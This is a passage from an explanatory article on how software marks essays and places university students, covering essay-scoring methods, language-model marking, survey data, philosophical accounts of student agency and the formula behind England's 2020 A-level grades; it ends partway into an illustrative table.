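# Loss of human agency when algorithms grade and place university students

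## How algorithms grade and place students

Universities use software to mark students' work, rank applicants, and assign students to programmes and courses. Such software is an automated decision system, meaning its output settles or feeds into a decision about a person. That person, here a student or applicant, is called the decision subject. Researchers have worked on scoring essays by computer since the 1960s, and admissions bodies in several countries have long used algorithms to allocate places. The recent change is mostly that such systems take less time and effort to set up. With a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, a lecturer can get a mark for an essay in seconds without building anything.

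Even before universities used algorithms, students did not set their own grades. A lecturer did, or an examiner they had never met, and admissions offices rejected applicants with little explanation. So it is not obvious what a student loses when a program produces the mark, if the mark is fair. That depends a good deal on what the software does and who looks at its output.

### From an essay to a decision

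In a hypothetical case, a student at a British university hands in a 2,000-word history essay, which is the whole assessment for the course. The essay gets 69 out of 100, one mark below the 70 needed for a First, the top class.

Four steps lead from the student's work to its consequence. First, the marker or the program receives an input, which here is the text of the essay. An admissions system might take in school grades, test results and a personal statement. The marker or the program then gives the input a score, 69. Next, the university compares the score with a threshold, 70. Because the score is below the threshold, the decision is an upper second instead of a First. Further decisions may depend on that one, such as whether the student gets a scholarship or a place on a master's course that requires a First.

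Software can take over any of these steps and leave the rest to people. University record systems have averaged marks and compared the averages with class boundaries for decades. Few people object, because the arithmetic requires no judgement once someone has chosen 70 as the boundary. Producing the 69 does require judgement. Marking, or grading, means judging a piece of work and giving it a score, and two competent markers could easily give this essay 67 and 72. A gap of that size would make little difference to the student over most of the scale, but here it determines the class.

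### How software scores an essay

Automated essay scoring, in which software marks written work, began with Project Essay Grade, which the American educational psychologist Ellis Page started in the mid-1960s. Page accepted that a computer could not observe the qualities a teacher cares about, such as the strength of an argument, but it could count features that tend to accompany them: essay length, average word length and the number of commas. He called these features "proxes", short for approximations.

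The method is linear regression. A researcher takes a set of essays that people have already marked, measures the chosen features (x₁, x₂ and so on) in each, and looks for the weights (b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on) with which the formula

mark = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

comes closest to the human marks. "Closest" usually means that the weights make the sum of the squared differences between predicted and human marks as small as possible. To score a new essay, the program measures the same features and applies the weights.

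Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regression starts at 15 points, adds 1.5 points for every hundred words and 6 points for each letter of average word length, and subtracts 3 points for each error per hundred words. The history essay has 2,000 words, an average word length of five letters and two errors per hundred words, so its mark is 15 + 30 + 30 − 6 = 69. Another hundred words in the same style would raise the mark to 70.5, a First, regardless of their content.

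Later systems worked on the same principle but measured better features of the writing. E-rater, which the Educational Testing Service in the United States began using in 1999 for the business-school admissions test GMAT, combined error rates in grammar and usage with measures of organisation, development and vocabulary. Critics' main complaint was the same as for early systems, that they were consistent but captured mostly the surface of the writing.

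A regression model has to be trained on essays marked by people, typically hundreds of them, and often on a new set for each question. Testing companies have that many marked essays, but a lecturer setting a new question for sixty students does not. This partly explains why automated essay scoring was long used mainly in large standardised tests and hardly at all in ordinary university courses.

Language models removed that obstacle. A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns from a vast amount of earlier writing. To mark an essay with one, a person supplies the essay and instructions, which normally include a rubric, a marking scheme that lists the criteria and describes what earns each level. The model then generates a mark and, if instructed, reasons for it. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs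 and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this method on about 1,500 essays from trial school exams in Estonia. The rubric had nine criteria, including argumentation, use of source material and punctuation, each worth up to 3 points, for a total of 27. The researchers gave the models only the rubric and the essay to be marked, without any marked essays as examples. A university lecturer could use the same method.

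The language model can do without a stock of marked essays, but it still depends on people to write the marking criteria and the instructions. Jisc, the UK's digital agency for education, ran a trial of marking tools with colleges and universities, and participants noticed that clearly defined criteria made the output more accurate and consistent, according to Knowledgespeak, a trade news service. Defining criteria clearly is difficult when one of them is whether a title is "captivating", as in the Estonian rubric. Small changes in the wording of the instructions can also shift the scores substantially.

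People also have to mark some of the essays themselves to check whether the machine's marks are any good. But human markers don't always agree. In Estonia's upper secondary exam, two people mark each essay without seeing the other's score, and a third marks it if they differ by more than 30%. Karjus and colleagues report that 5.5% of 7,220 essays needed a third marker in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. They found that the models' scores tended to fall within the range of the human ones, whereas Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) covers research in which the AI's marks tended to be higher.

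Anyone who has the regression's weights can work out exactly where each point of the 69 came from. The language model can write a paragraph of reasons for the score, but that paragraph is also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at the number.

### Three kinds of placement

Placement means assigning a student to a university, a programme or a course level. Three kinds of calculation are called placement, and each leaves different decisions to people.

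To rank applicants, a university might weight school grades at 60%, an entrance test at 30% and an essay at 10%, then offer its 200 places to the applicants with the highest totals. Automated essay scoring can contribute to such a ranking (Virginia Tech pairs a software reader with a human one on applicants' short essays). The threshold depends on who else applies, so a total of 81 may win a place one year and miss it the next because stronger people applied.

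Matching begins after universities have ranked their applicants and, usually, applicants have listed the programmes they want. An algorithm then fits the lists together. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Suppose Ana and Ben both want law first and history second, and law has one place left and ranks Ben higher. In the first round both apply to law, which provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to history, which keeps her unless it needs her place for an applicant it ranks higher. The rounds continue until no rejected applicant has a programme left to try, and the provisional places then become final. At that point, no applicant and programme would both prefer each other to the match they got. The algorithm applies preferences and rankings that came from elsewhere, as France's national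 admissions platforms have done, and does not assess merit itself. Much therefore depends on who wrote the rankings and how.

Predicting which course level suits a student is a separate task, often done after admission. Many American colleges must decide whether a new student can start college-level mathematics or should take a remedial course first. A college can use earlier students' records to fit a statistical model that relates school grades and test scores to the chance of passing the college-level course, then apply it to new students. If the college sets its threshold at 60% and the model puts a student's chance at 57%, she goes into the remedial course. She is placed there because of a forecast about her, not because others are competing for the seat. Since she does not take the college-level course that term, nobody finds out whether she would have passed it.

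Karjus and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act uses the same high-risk category for AI systems that evaluate learning outcomes, determine admission or assign people to educational pathways.

### The software's role beside a human marker

The same program can affect the history essay's grade a little or a lot, depending on where in the grading process the university uses it. Much depends on human review, in which a person examines the program's output, before or after it takes effect, and can change it.

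When a program is the only marker, the grade it produces, say a 69, goes on the student's record. Any human review comes afterwards, and probably only if the student complains. This is routine for work with one right answer but still unusual for essays, at least openly. *How do Imperial educators use AI for assessment?* (Daka, 2026) found that practice at Imperial College London ranges from automated problem sets to AI-assisted marking.

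When a program is the first marker, it proposes a mark, such as 69, and a person confirms or changes it. Fortune (2025) interviewed a teaching assistant, also a full-time student with a job, who had between 70 and 90 papers to grade. The assistant gave ChatGPT the rubric and an example of a good paper, then reviewed and edited its output. People may also check only some of the marking. New Zealand's Qualifications Authority uses AI to mark reading, writing and mathematics tests in schools, and it cut the number of human check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026, according to a teachers' union paper covered in the Otago Daily Times article *'AI should assist teachers, not replace them'*. The authority defends the AI by saying that it agrees with human markers more than 80% of the time. The union concedes that this is as good as the agreement between two human markers on those tests, but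 says agreement is significantly weaker on complex work.

When a program acts as second marker, it and a person both score the essay. If their marks differ, as they would if the lecturer gave the history essay 74 and the program gave it 69, someone has to read it again. *AI's Effect on Grading, Assessment, and Course Evaluation* (Hall, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that Panagiotis Ipeirotis of New York University used in 2025. An AI voice agent gave his 36 students an oral exam, and three language models graded the transcripts, as did Ipeirotis and a teaching assistant. The human graders mostly agreed with the models.

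A program used as a sorter gives no marks and only organises work for people to review. Watkins, in *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide*, describes Gradescope, a product common in mathematics courses, which scans handwritten answers and arranges them so that a lecturer can grade them more easily. He distinguishes this from generative AI, which automates the judgement as well as the logistics of marking. The distinction is useful, though sorting can involve some judgement too. For example, a university might use software to select every essay within two marks of a class boundary for another human reading. If the boundary is 70, whoever chose the two-mark rule has decided that an essay marked 66 will not be reread, even if it deserved a 71.

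One of these roles can also become another in practice. If an algorithm marks first and the human checker never changes its marks, the algorithm is effectively the sole marker, and a student who receives a 69 can't tell from the mark whether this happened.

### How common AI marking is

Few university teachers say that they grade with AI. The most direct figures come from a US survey of 1,057 college teachers, conducted between 29 October and 26 November 2025 and reported in *The AI Challenge* (2026) by Elon University and the American Association of Colleges and Universities. Of the respondents, 2% used generative AI "a lot" to grade student work, 9% used it "a little" and 88% did not use it for grading. Somewhat more used it to give feedback on papers and projects (5% "a lot" and 14% "a little"). When asked about a teacher who grades essays with AI, 71% regarded this as cheating and 10%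 called it legitimate.

The survey's sample was not scientific, and the organisers warn against generalising from it. It also leaned towards people with little reason to automate grading. Some 88% of respondents most often taught classes of 40 students or fewer, and 39% were full professors. The survey went to faculty members, so it would have missed teaching assistants who use ChatGPT to grade large numbers of papers. Respondents may also have underreported a practice that most of their colleagues call cheating.

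Anthropic (2025), which makes the language model Claude, analysed about 74,000 conversations from May and June 2025 in which people with higher-education email addresses used Claude for teaching or administrative work. Assessing students accounted for 7% of these conversations, but this doesn't measure how many lecturers mark this way. In 48.9% of the conversations about student records and evaluation, the user handed the task over to Claude instead of working through it together. For admissions and enrolment, the share was 44.7%. Anthropic could not tell how much of the output was used in final grades.

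Surveys from 2026 show AI spreading through university teaching, but they don't measure its use in marking separately. Digital Education Council's *AI in Higher Education Global Survey 2026* (2026) found that 77% of teachers worldwide use AI in their teaching, up from 61% a year before, but only 54% do in the United States and Canada. An older British survey, Jisc's *2024/5 UK higher education teaching staff digital experience insights survey findings*, put the figure at 37%, up from 24% the previous year. EDUCAUSE's *The Impact of AI on Learning Assessment* (2026), a survey of 438 faculty and staff in the United States and elsewhere who design or deliver assessments, found in March 2026 that most used AI to create and administer assessments, which is not the same as grading them.

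Teachers who draft quiz questions with a chatbot can also grade with it, so the 11% from late 2025 is more likely to be too low for today than too high. Hall, whose report was funded by a vendor of assessment software, expects AI grading to grow as the companies behind universities' course platforms build grading tools into them. Lecturers who hold back may have reasons other than how well the tools grade. Cameron Blevins, a historian at the University of Colorado Denver, ran three old student essays through a custom AI grader in 2024 and got grades much like his own. He still hasn't used it on his students, because he is unsure what grading is for if a machine does it.

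Universities have adopted these tools faster than they have made rules for them. In the American survey, 48% of respondents said their institution had written guidelines on using generative AI in teaching and learning, and 39% said it had not. At Imperial, Daka found strict policies on students' use of AI but apparently no firm guidance on how much marking lecturers may delegate to it.

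## What counts as losing agency

If a language model gives the history essay the same 69 as the lecturer did, one outside judge has replaced another, and it is hard to name anything the student could do before that she can't do now. She may still complain that a program marks badly or unfairly, but according to this objection, she has lost nothing if it marks as well as the lecturer did.

The objection is right that no program can take the power to decide from a student, because she never had it. But people can have a good deal of control over decisions that others make. A defendant doesn't write the verdict, yet it matters to her whether she could have known the law, whether the court listened to her and whether anyone can overturn the conviction.

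Agency here means a person's ability to affect, understand, contest and choose among the decisions that shape their life. It helps to split a student's agency into five abilities, because a university can remove one and leave the others intact.

### Five abilities

The most basic form of agency is the ability to affect the result through one's own work. A student has it if a better essay would have earned a better mark, even if she doesn't know what would have made the essay better. Nobody can tell from her mark alone whether she had it, because that depends on what mark a different essay would have received. The best-known case of its loss is England's 2020 exam grades, which depended partly on how earlier pupils at the same school had done.

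A student also needs to know the marking standard before she starts, so that she can plan her work around it. If she knows that a quarter of the marks are for using primary sources, she can spend a week in the archive. Finding out after she submits the essay may help with her next one, but it is too late to change this one.

After receiving a mark, a student may want to challenge it and have someone reconsider it on its merits. The ability to do this is usually called contestability. The response has to address the objection she raised. If she complains that the marker misread her argument, a letter confirming that the department added up the marks correctly does not address her complaint.

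Receiving an explanation is different from dealing with a person who has authority over the result and is accountable for it. A student can get a full and relevant explanation from a helpdesk that has no power to change the result, or have a mark changed by a dean who doesn't explain why.

Finally, a student may be able to choose among options, or decline. She might take a course that ends in a presentation, apply to another university, or ask for a human marker. An option counts only if she can use it without serious disadvantage. The right to refuse machine marking, for example, gives her little agency if refusing delays her degree by a term.

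These abilities support each other. Vredenburgh points out in *The Right to Explanation* that people can't use an explanation to overturn a refusal if there is no appeals process, and that an appeals process doesn't help people who can't tell whether they should appeal.

### Five cases

To isolate the effect of automation on these abilities, this section assumes that every system below works as intended, without error or bias. The marks are accurate, the arithmetic is correct and the lottery is not rigged. The language model appears twice because its effect depends on whether a professor takes responsibility for its marks.

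| Case | Affect the result by one's work | Know the standard and plan | Put one's case and get an answer | Face a person who answers for it | Choose or decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-marked multiple-choice exam, with an examiner who hears complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Admissions lottery above a minimum grade | Up to the minimum | The odds, not the outcome | Only about the conduct of the draw | Only for using a lottery | Yes, if other universities are open to her |
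| Human marker with no criteria and no reasons | Yes | Hardly | No | No | Hardly |
| Published admissions formula with no exceptions | Yes | Yes, exactly | Only about wrong figures | Only for the formula | Yes, if other universities are open to her |
| Language model that matches the professor, alone | Yes, if the match is deep enough | As before | No | No | Hardly |
| The same model, with a professor who rereads on request | Yes, if the match is deep enough | As before | Yes | Yes | Hardly |

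Machines have scored multiple-choice answer sheets since the 1930s, with no person reading them. The student still knows the syllabus, and her answers determine her score. If she thinks a question has two defensible answers, she can write to the examiner, who may agree, change the answer key and rescan every sheet. She gets no credit for good reasoning written in the margin, but that is because the examiner chose multiple-choice questions. A human marker using a stencil would ignore the margin too.

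In the lottery, applicants above a minimum grade enter a draw for places, as applicants to Dutch medical schools did for many years. An applicant who has the minimum grade can do nothing more to improve her chance in that draw, but she can still plan around the odds. If three universities run separate draws, each with a one-in-four chance, entering all three gives her a 58% chance (1 − 0.75³) of at least one place. If she loses, she can dispute only whether the draw was honest, since no one judged her worse than the winners. All this is true whether the draw uses a computer or a drum of numbered balls. Many people think a lottery is a fair way to divide places among applicants who are all good enough, so losing one of the five abilities isn't always a wrong.

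The human marker in the third case returns an essay with only a mark of 58 on it. The department publishes no criteria and won't hear challenges to a marker's judgement. The student's work still affects her mark, since a better essay would probably have got more. But she couldn't plan by a standard she never saw, and nobody will tell her why she got 58 or consider whether it should be 62. Having a person make every decision didn't help her with any of this.

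The published formula is nearly the reverse. Suppose a university computes 0.6 × school grades + 0.4 × entrance test and admits everyone who reaches 80. An applicant whose grades average 78 already has 46.8 points, so she needs 33.2 more, which means 83 on the test. Hardly any human admissions office could tell her so precisely what to aim for. (If the university instead took the top 200, she could only estimate the threshold.) But she can't get the university to consider that her grades fell in the year her father was ill, because the formula has no place for that fact and the staff have no power to depart from the formula. She can only get errors corrected, such as a mistyped grade.

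The language model is the hardest case because its marks could match the professor's on the essays students wrote but not on others they could have written. Suppose the model gave each of last year's sixty essays the same mark as the professor. A program that rewards length might do the same if the better students happened to write more, but a student who then added a hundred words of padding would gain marks from the program and none from the professor. To find out whether the student's work counts in the same way for the model as for the professor, someone has to alter essays, by padding one or removing the argument from another, and check whether the model's marks still follow the professor's.

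Suppose the model passes that test too. The student who gets a 69 and thinks the marker overlooked her main point can ask the model why. It will generate reasons, but they may not be the real ones, and it has no authority over her record. If the professor rereads disputed essays and can change the mark, the student is in about the same position as before. If nobody does, she has lost the chance to be heard and to face someone responsible, even though her mark is what the professor would have given.

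This answers the objection, because equal marks show at most that the student's work counts as it did before, not whether anyone will listen to her or take responsibility. Automation is neither necessary nor sufficient for the loss of agency. The student lost more with the silent human marker than with the scanner, and she kept nearly all her agency with the exam and with the model backed by a professor.

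Software could make the loss of agency much more common even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for that loss, just as smoking causes most cases of lung cancer without being necessary or sufficient for the disease. Several philosophers and lawyers argue that software does have this effect.

### Getting an answer from someone

Citron's *Technological Due Process* made an early version of the case in 2008. She wrote about American government agencies, which had begun to use software to cut off welfare benefits, bar people from flights and pursue parents for child support. Her argument starts from due process, the constitutional requirement that the government notify people of a decision against them and give them a chance to respond.

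1. Notice helps a person only if it gives reasons that she can dispute.
2. A hearing helps only if the official in charge is prepared to find the decision wrong.
3. Some automated systems keep no record of the facts and rules behind each step, so nobody can reconstruct the reasons.
4. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right.
5. So people can receive a notice and a hearing and still have no real chance to contest the decision.

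Citron adds that programmers change rules when they translate them into code. The changed rules can determine the outcome of thousands of cases without the public debate that an agency's official rules would require.

Citron accepts the benefits that defenders of automation point to: software applies the same rule to everyone, costs less and saves people a trip to an office. But part of the saving comes from having fewer staff. Florida's Department of Children and Family Services shrank its workforce by 43% after it automated benefits, and Texas expected to cut 60% of the workers who decided eligibility. Those were often the people an applicant would have asked for an explanation. The fall in human check markers in New Zealand's school tests also leaves fewer people to ask, whatever it does to accuracy.

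Cost makes the problem harder to fix. Under the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*, American courts decide how much procedural protection a person is due by weighing its benefit against its expense. Citron expects this test to fail for software, because working out how a system reaches its decisions is expensive while the benefit is spread over many people. For example, a hypothetical $20,000 expert examination would seem absurd for correcting one student's mark. It would cost only $10 per student if the same flaw affected 2,000 students, but students who complain usually do so alone.

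Her argument needs some adjustment to apply to universities. Due process binds American public bodies, and the systems she described mostly applied rules that programmers had written by hand. A language model has no such code for the marking criteria, but the lecturer who writes its instructions can change the standard in much the same way. She may ask her class to "show independent thought" and then tell the model to reward arguments absent from the set reading. A student who defended a familiar view with her own reasons would have done what the class was asked to do, but could lose marks under instructions she never saw.

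The premise about hearing officers is an empirical claim about how people treat computers. If it's true, adding a human reviewer may help students less than universities expect. Otherwise, a right to a hearing keeps most of its value.

Officials can also use software to avoid responsibility. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Algorithms and Autonomy*, use the term agency laundering for when someone makes a morally doubtful decision and distances themselves from it by attributing it to an algorithm. A lecturer who answers a complaint with "that's the mark the system gave you" is doing this if she chose the system, wrote its instructions and could overrule it. People also attribute decisions to committees and regulations, but a student can ask a committee member what happened at the meeting, so a program is a more convenient excuse.

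### Knowing the rules

Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation is probably the closest of these accounts to a student's situation. One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate schoolteachers and used in deciding whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why.

Her central idea is informed self-advocacy, which combines three things people want from institutions with power over them: to have a say in the rules, to plan their conduct by those rules, and to hold decision-makers accountable for mistakes and unfairness.

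1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within institutions that are hierarchical and that they can't realistically avoid.
2. Opaque rules and opaque algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide them at a tolerable cost.

If all four hold, people have a right to an explanation. Vredenburgh says herself that the argument is not specific to computers. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom human officials arrest and execute without telling him the charge. The argument also applies to the marker who wrote "58" without explanation.

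Premise 1 can apply to universities even though nobody has to enrol. Vredenburgh counts an institution as non-voluntary if it distributes goods that matter for justice and the benefits of taking part are very high. A university plausibly qualifies if most well-paid jobs require a degree, but an evening class in watercolours doesn't.

Supporting premise 3 requires showing that plain evidence that something went wrong would not be enough. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013, took a personality test for each and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination because Behm had bipolar disorder, and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and they would have learned very little from the word "red". They would have needed to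 know what the test was for and why the employer thought it relevant.

The explanation a student needs depends on what she wants to do. If she is planning her next essay, it helps to know that essays that deal with contrary evidence generally get higher marks. If she wants to dispute her mark of 69, she needs to know which rule the marker applied and the reason for it. If the rule is, for example, that an essay can't get a First without dealing with contrary evidence, she can reply that she did so on page six.

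Premise 4 faces a dilemma, which Vredenburgh sets out. A simple explanation may leave out too much to be useful, while a detailed one is useless to people who can't follow it and expensive to tailor to each of them. She answers that a general description of the rules is often enough. For example, the Australian government's program for detecting welfare overpayments assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year. Once campaigners had publicised this, seasonal workers could see why their debt notices were wrong without knowing how their own debts had been calculated. For people who need more help, Vredenburgh wants institutions to provide free experts and advocates, as welfare offices once provided caseworkers. At a university, a personal tutor or a students' union adviser could fill this role.

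Publicity worked for the Australian rule because the rule could be stated in a sentence. A language model's marking may not follow any such rule, and a tidy summary could make students think they understand it when they don't. Where a decision distributes serious harms or things people are entitled to, Vredenburgh would rule out opaque procedures that leave people unable to learn how to meet the rules. For benefits that people compete for, she allows vaguer explanations as long as all the competitors are equally well informed. Marks seem closer to entitlements, since a student who meets the standard for a First is owed one however many others meet it. A place on an oversubscribed course is closer to a benefit people compete for. If that is right, universities owe students fuller explanations of marks than of admissions decisions, even though admissions decisions might seem more important.

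*No right to an explanation* argues that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, even for a specific bureaucratic decision. A university could accept this and still have good reason to explain its marks, since a student who can't plan or complain is worse off even if no one has violated her rights. The dispute over rights matters more for what she can demand than for whether she has lost something.

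Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, asks for more than explanation. He uses "algocracy" for a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits participation and comprehension.
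3. So that reliance threatens legitimacy.

Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each product to whatever shelf has space. Workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions. For public decisions, he thinks knowing a system's purpose isn't enough. People must also be able to scrutinise the factors that produce the result, though they needn't follow every detail.

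One could respond by building systems that people understand. Danaher agrees this may be possible in principle but sees three obstacles: trade secrets and government secrecy protect many systems, machine learning produces rules that even its programmers struggle to interpret, and each algorithm depends on others beneath it. One could also argue that the real threat comes from the experts who design the software. Danaher replies that rule by such an elite would be no more legitimate, and that the experts can also lose their understanding of the systems as these develop.

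The published formula counts against Danaher's second premise as a general rule, because it makes an admissions decision easier to understand than a tutor's impression would. The premise is more convincing for language models. The first premise is hard to apply to marking. Danaher is concerned with public procedures that exercise coercive power over citizens, and people have never thought an exam illegitimate because candidates took no part in grading it. A student can reasonably ask to understand the standard and to challenge her mark, but hardly to take part in the marking. Admission to public universities is closer to Danaher's concern, because taxpayers and applicants have some claim to help decide who gets in and on what grounds.

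*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies to Danaher that opacity matters because it leads to violations of people's rights and of obligations towards them, so opacity itself may not be what makes such a system illegitimate. On that view, a university that used a model nobody could interpret would have to be judged by the consequences, such as whether a student with a valid complaint could still win it.

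Such systems can produce better results than people do, and Danaher doesn't recommend removing them. He takes seriously, but doesn't endorse, the argument that automation could protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias. A loss of comprehension is one drawback to weigh against such benefits.

### Being judged as an individual

The admissions formula had no field for facts like the father's illness, which raises a further complaint. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) discusses individual justice, the idea from legal philosophy that people deserve to be assessed case by case, as unique individuals. A statistical model gives the same output to everyone with the same features. It therefore generalises about people even if it passes computer scientists' tests of "individual fairness", which require similar people to get similar results.

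Even if an algorithm uses more features, applicants are still assessed as members of a group. If the university creates a box for "family illness", an applicant who ticks it is grouped with everyone else who did, whether the illness lasted a week or a year.

Human admissions tutors also generalise, often less openly. Someone who has read four thousand applications will have views about particular schools. A rival principle, which Binns traces to Aristotle, is that like cases deserve like treatment. Software usually does well by that standard, since most predictive models give identical answers to identical inputs. A tutor who makes an exception for an applicant whose father is ill has to decide what to do about the next applicant, whose mother was ill for less time.

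The argument from individual justice is weaker for marking than it first appears. A language model processes the whole essay, and no two essays are alike, so the complaint about crude categories has less force than against a two-part formula. The essay doesn't include the student's circumstances, but many universities deliberately hide these from human markers too, through anonymous submission. In admissions, the argument supports letting applicants raise facts that the system doesn't collect. This would allow them to put their case without requiring a person to make every decision.

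The lottery showed that an applicant can have very little control and still have no grievance. To tell when a loss is wrong, Rubel and colleagues argue that a system respects people's autonomy only if those subject to it could reasonably endorse it. That depends on whether the system is reliable, whether it holds people responsible for things beyond their control, how much is at stake and whether it burdens some people more than others. They apply this test to value-added models, which try to isolate each teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores. Teachers had grounds to reject a model that could lead to them losing their jobs because of unreliable scores, influenced by things they couldn't control.

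Applicants of roughly equal merit could reasonably endorse an honest lottery, since nobody is blamed for losing. It is less clear whether the student sent to remedial mathematics because of a 57% forecast could endorse her placement. The forecast used her own grades, but also the results of earlier students who resembled her, which she didn't control. Whether she could reasonably object depends partly on how much a remedial term disadvantages her. People will disagree about cases like hers, and they can use the test to identify what to argue about, but it won't settle the disagreement.

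The philosopher Carina Prunkl separates two parts of autonomy: whether a person's values and motives are really her own, and whether she has meaningful options to act on them. Almost everything above concerns options, and none of the five abilities covers whether a student's values are her own. A student who learns that a model likes a certain kind of essay, and writes that kind for three years, might keep all five abilities but end up with someone else's idea of good writing. Students have always written to please their examiners, but examiners differ, whereas one model could mark essays at hundreds of universities. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of researchers held in June 2025, records a similar concern that AI could make people think more alike.

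### The student's control and the marker's

Debates about AI in education often treat teachers' and students' agency together. Viberg and colleagues want both groups to remain active decision-makers who can interpret, adapt or override what an AI system produces. This aim is sensible for teaching, where teachers and students usually work together. In marking and admissions, however, staff have power over students, and giving staff more control can leave students with less.

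The silent marker could give any mark for any reason, which left the student worse off. A detailed rubric that binds the professor reduces her control but lets students know what to aim for. Some professors resent such rubrics because they can't reward a brilliant essay that ignores the question. The teaching assistant who edited ChatGPT's marks also kept control of the marking. Whether the students had any control depends on what they knew about the standard and whether they could get a mark reconsidered, and his editing did not determine either.

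The common phrase "human in the loop" has the same limitation. Danaher takes it from the debate about military drones. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a person's command, one with a human on the loop acts by itself but a person can intervene, and one with a human out of the loop acts without supervision. These categories describe the operator's position, not how much control the target has. Likewise, a university that promises a human in the loop tells students that a staff member is involved, but not whether they can reach that person or get an answer.

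Teachers can also lose control in ways that hurt students. If a department requires lecturers to accept a grading program's marks, a lecturer who agrees that a student deserved 72 can't change the program's 69. In this case, whether the student can talk to someone with authority over the mark depends on whether the lecturer has that authority.

Viberg and colleagues raise the hopeful possibility that automation could increase human agency, even without a person overseeing each task, if it frees time for something better. Marking sixty essays at twenty minutes each takes a lecturer twenty hours. Suppose a model does the marking, and she spends ten of those hours talking to each student for ten minutes about the essay and the mark, with the power to change it. She would make fewer decisions, but the students would have more chance to put their case than most of them get now. However, Viberg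 and colleagues also describe institutional pressure to cut costs, and the university might use the freed time to give her a second course to teach. The students would then get the model's marks without the conversations.

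## England's 2020 exam grades and control over one's own result

In August 2020, about 275,000 students in England received A-level grades without taking the exams. A levels are subject exams that students take at about 18, usually in three subjects, and universities admit people largely on the results. On 18 March 2020, as schools prepared to close because of Covid-19, the government had cancelled that summer's exams but promised students grades so that they could still go on to university or work.

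Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to produce the grades. On 31 March, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed it to maintain standards as far as possible and to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years. Ofqual explained its approach in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), an interim report published on results day. Its first aim was to give students the grades they would most likely have got in the exams. It also aimed to use one method for as many students as possible, avoid systematically advantaging any group, design a procedure that exam boards could carry out on time, and be transparent where possible. After a public consultation, Ofqual made clear that transparency ranked below the other aims.

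Unlike the first aim, which concerns individual students, Williamson's direction concerns the national results. A model could reproduce the previous year's national results exactly and still give thousands of students the wrong grade, and there were no exam papers to check individual grades against.

### How the model produced a grade

Ofqual asked schools to grade each student in each subject and rank her against the school's other students in that subject. The grade, which Ofqual called the centre assessment grade, was the one her teachers thought she would most likely have got. Ofqual told schools not to reveal the grade or the rank to students or parents, so that teachers could judge without pressure.

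Ofqual asked for rankings because teachers seem to be better at ranking students than at predicting their grades. Earlier research had found that about a third of teachers' estimates were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. But the estimates correlated well with the real grades, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.85. A teacher who puts every pupil one grade too high still ranks them correctly. So in all but small classes, the model used the rankings and ignored the teachers' grades.

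For A levels, the exam boards went through five steps:

1. They worked out what share of the school's students had reached each grade in the subject between 2017 and 2019.
2. They compared this year's students with those earlier ones by their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. To do this, they divided students nationally into ten bands by average GCSE grade and looked up how each band had gone on to do in the A-level subject. In Ofqual's example, 36.1% of students in the top band got an A*, the highest grade, against 0.5% in the fifth band.
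3. They combined the past results with this comparison to predict what share of this year's students would reach each grade.
4. They handed out the predicted grades in rank order, starting from the top.
5. They gave each student a mark on an artificial scale, with 100 marks to a grade, and moved the grade boundaries nationally to bring the overall results close to those expected for the subject.

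The formula for the third step is

Pₖⱼ = (1 − rⱼ)cₖⱼ + rⱼ(cₖⱼ + qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ)

which simplifies to

Pₖⱼ = cₖⱼ + rⱼ(qₖⱼ − pₖⱼ).

Here j is the school, k is the grade, and every share is the share of students at grade k or higher:

- Pₖⱼ is the share predicted for this year's students.
- cₖⱼ is the share among the school's past students.
- pₖⱼ is the share that national patterns would have predicted for those past students from their GCSEs.
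- qₖⱼ is the share that national patterns predict for this year's students from their GCSEs.
- rⱼ is the proportion of students whose GCSE records the boards could find, among past students or this year's, whichever proportion is lower.

If the boards could find no GCSE records, r was 0 and the prediction was just the school's past results. A student's own GCSEs affected the prediction for her class but did not determine her individual grade.

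Ofqual treated small classes differently because a few past results are a poor guide to how a few new students will do. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry, n, and the total past entry, m, which is 1 ÷ (0.5/n + 0.5/m). Students got their teachers' grades if this was less than 5, and grades based only on the statistics if it was more than 15. In between, the model blended the two. For a school that entered the same number of students every year, the measure is one and a half times the class size. Teachers' grades therefore had full weight in a class of three, 30% in a class of eight, and none in a class of ten or more.

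### A class of 20

Suppose a school has 20 students taking A-level history and had 60 over the previous three years, none of whom got an A*. Amina is this year's top-ranked student. Her teachers gave her an A*, and her GCSE results put her in the top band nationally. The boards can find GCSE records for 57 of the 60 past students (95%) and 18 of this year's 20 (90%), so r is 0.9. These figures and the others below are invented.

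| Grade or higher | Past students (c) | Expected of past students (p) | Expected of this year's (q) | Prediction (P) | Students, by the model | Students, by teachers' grades |
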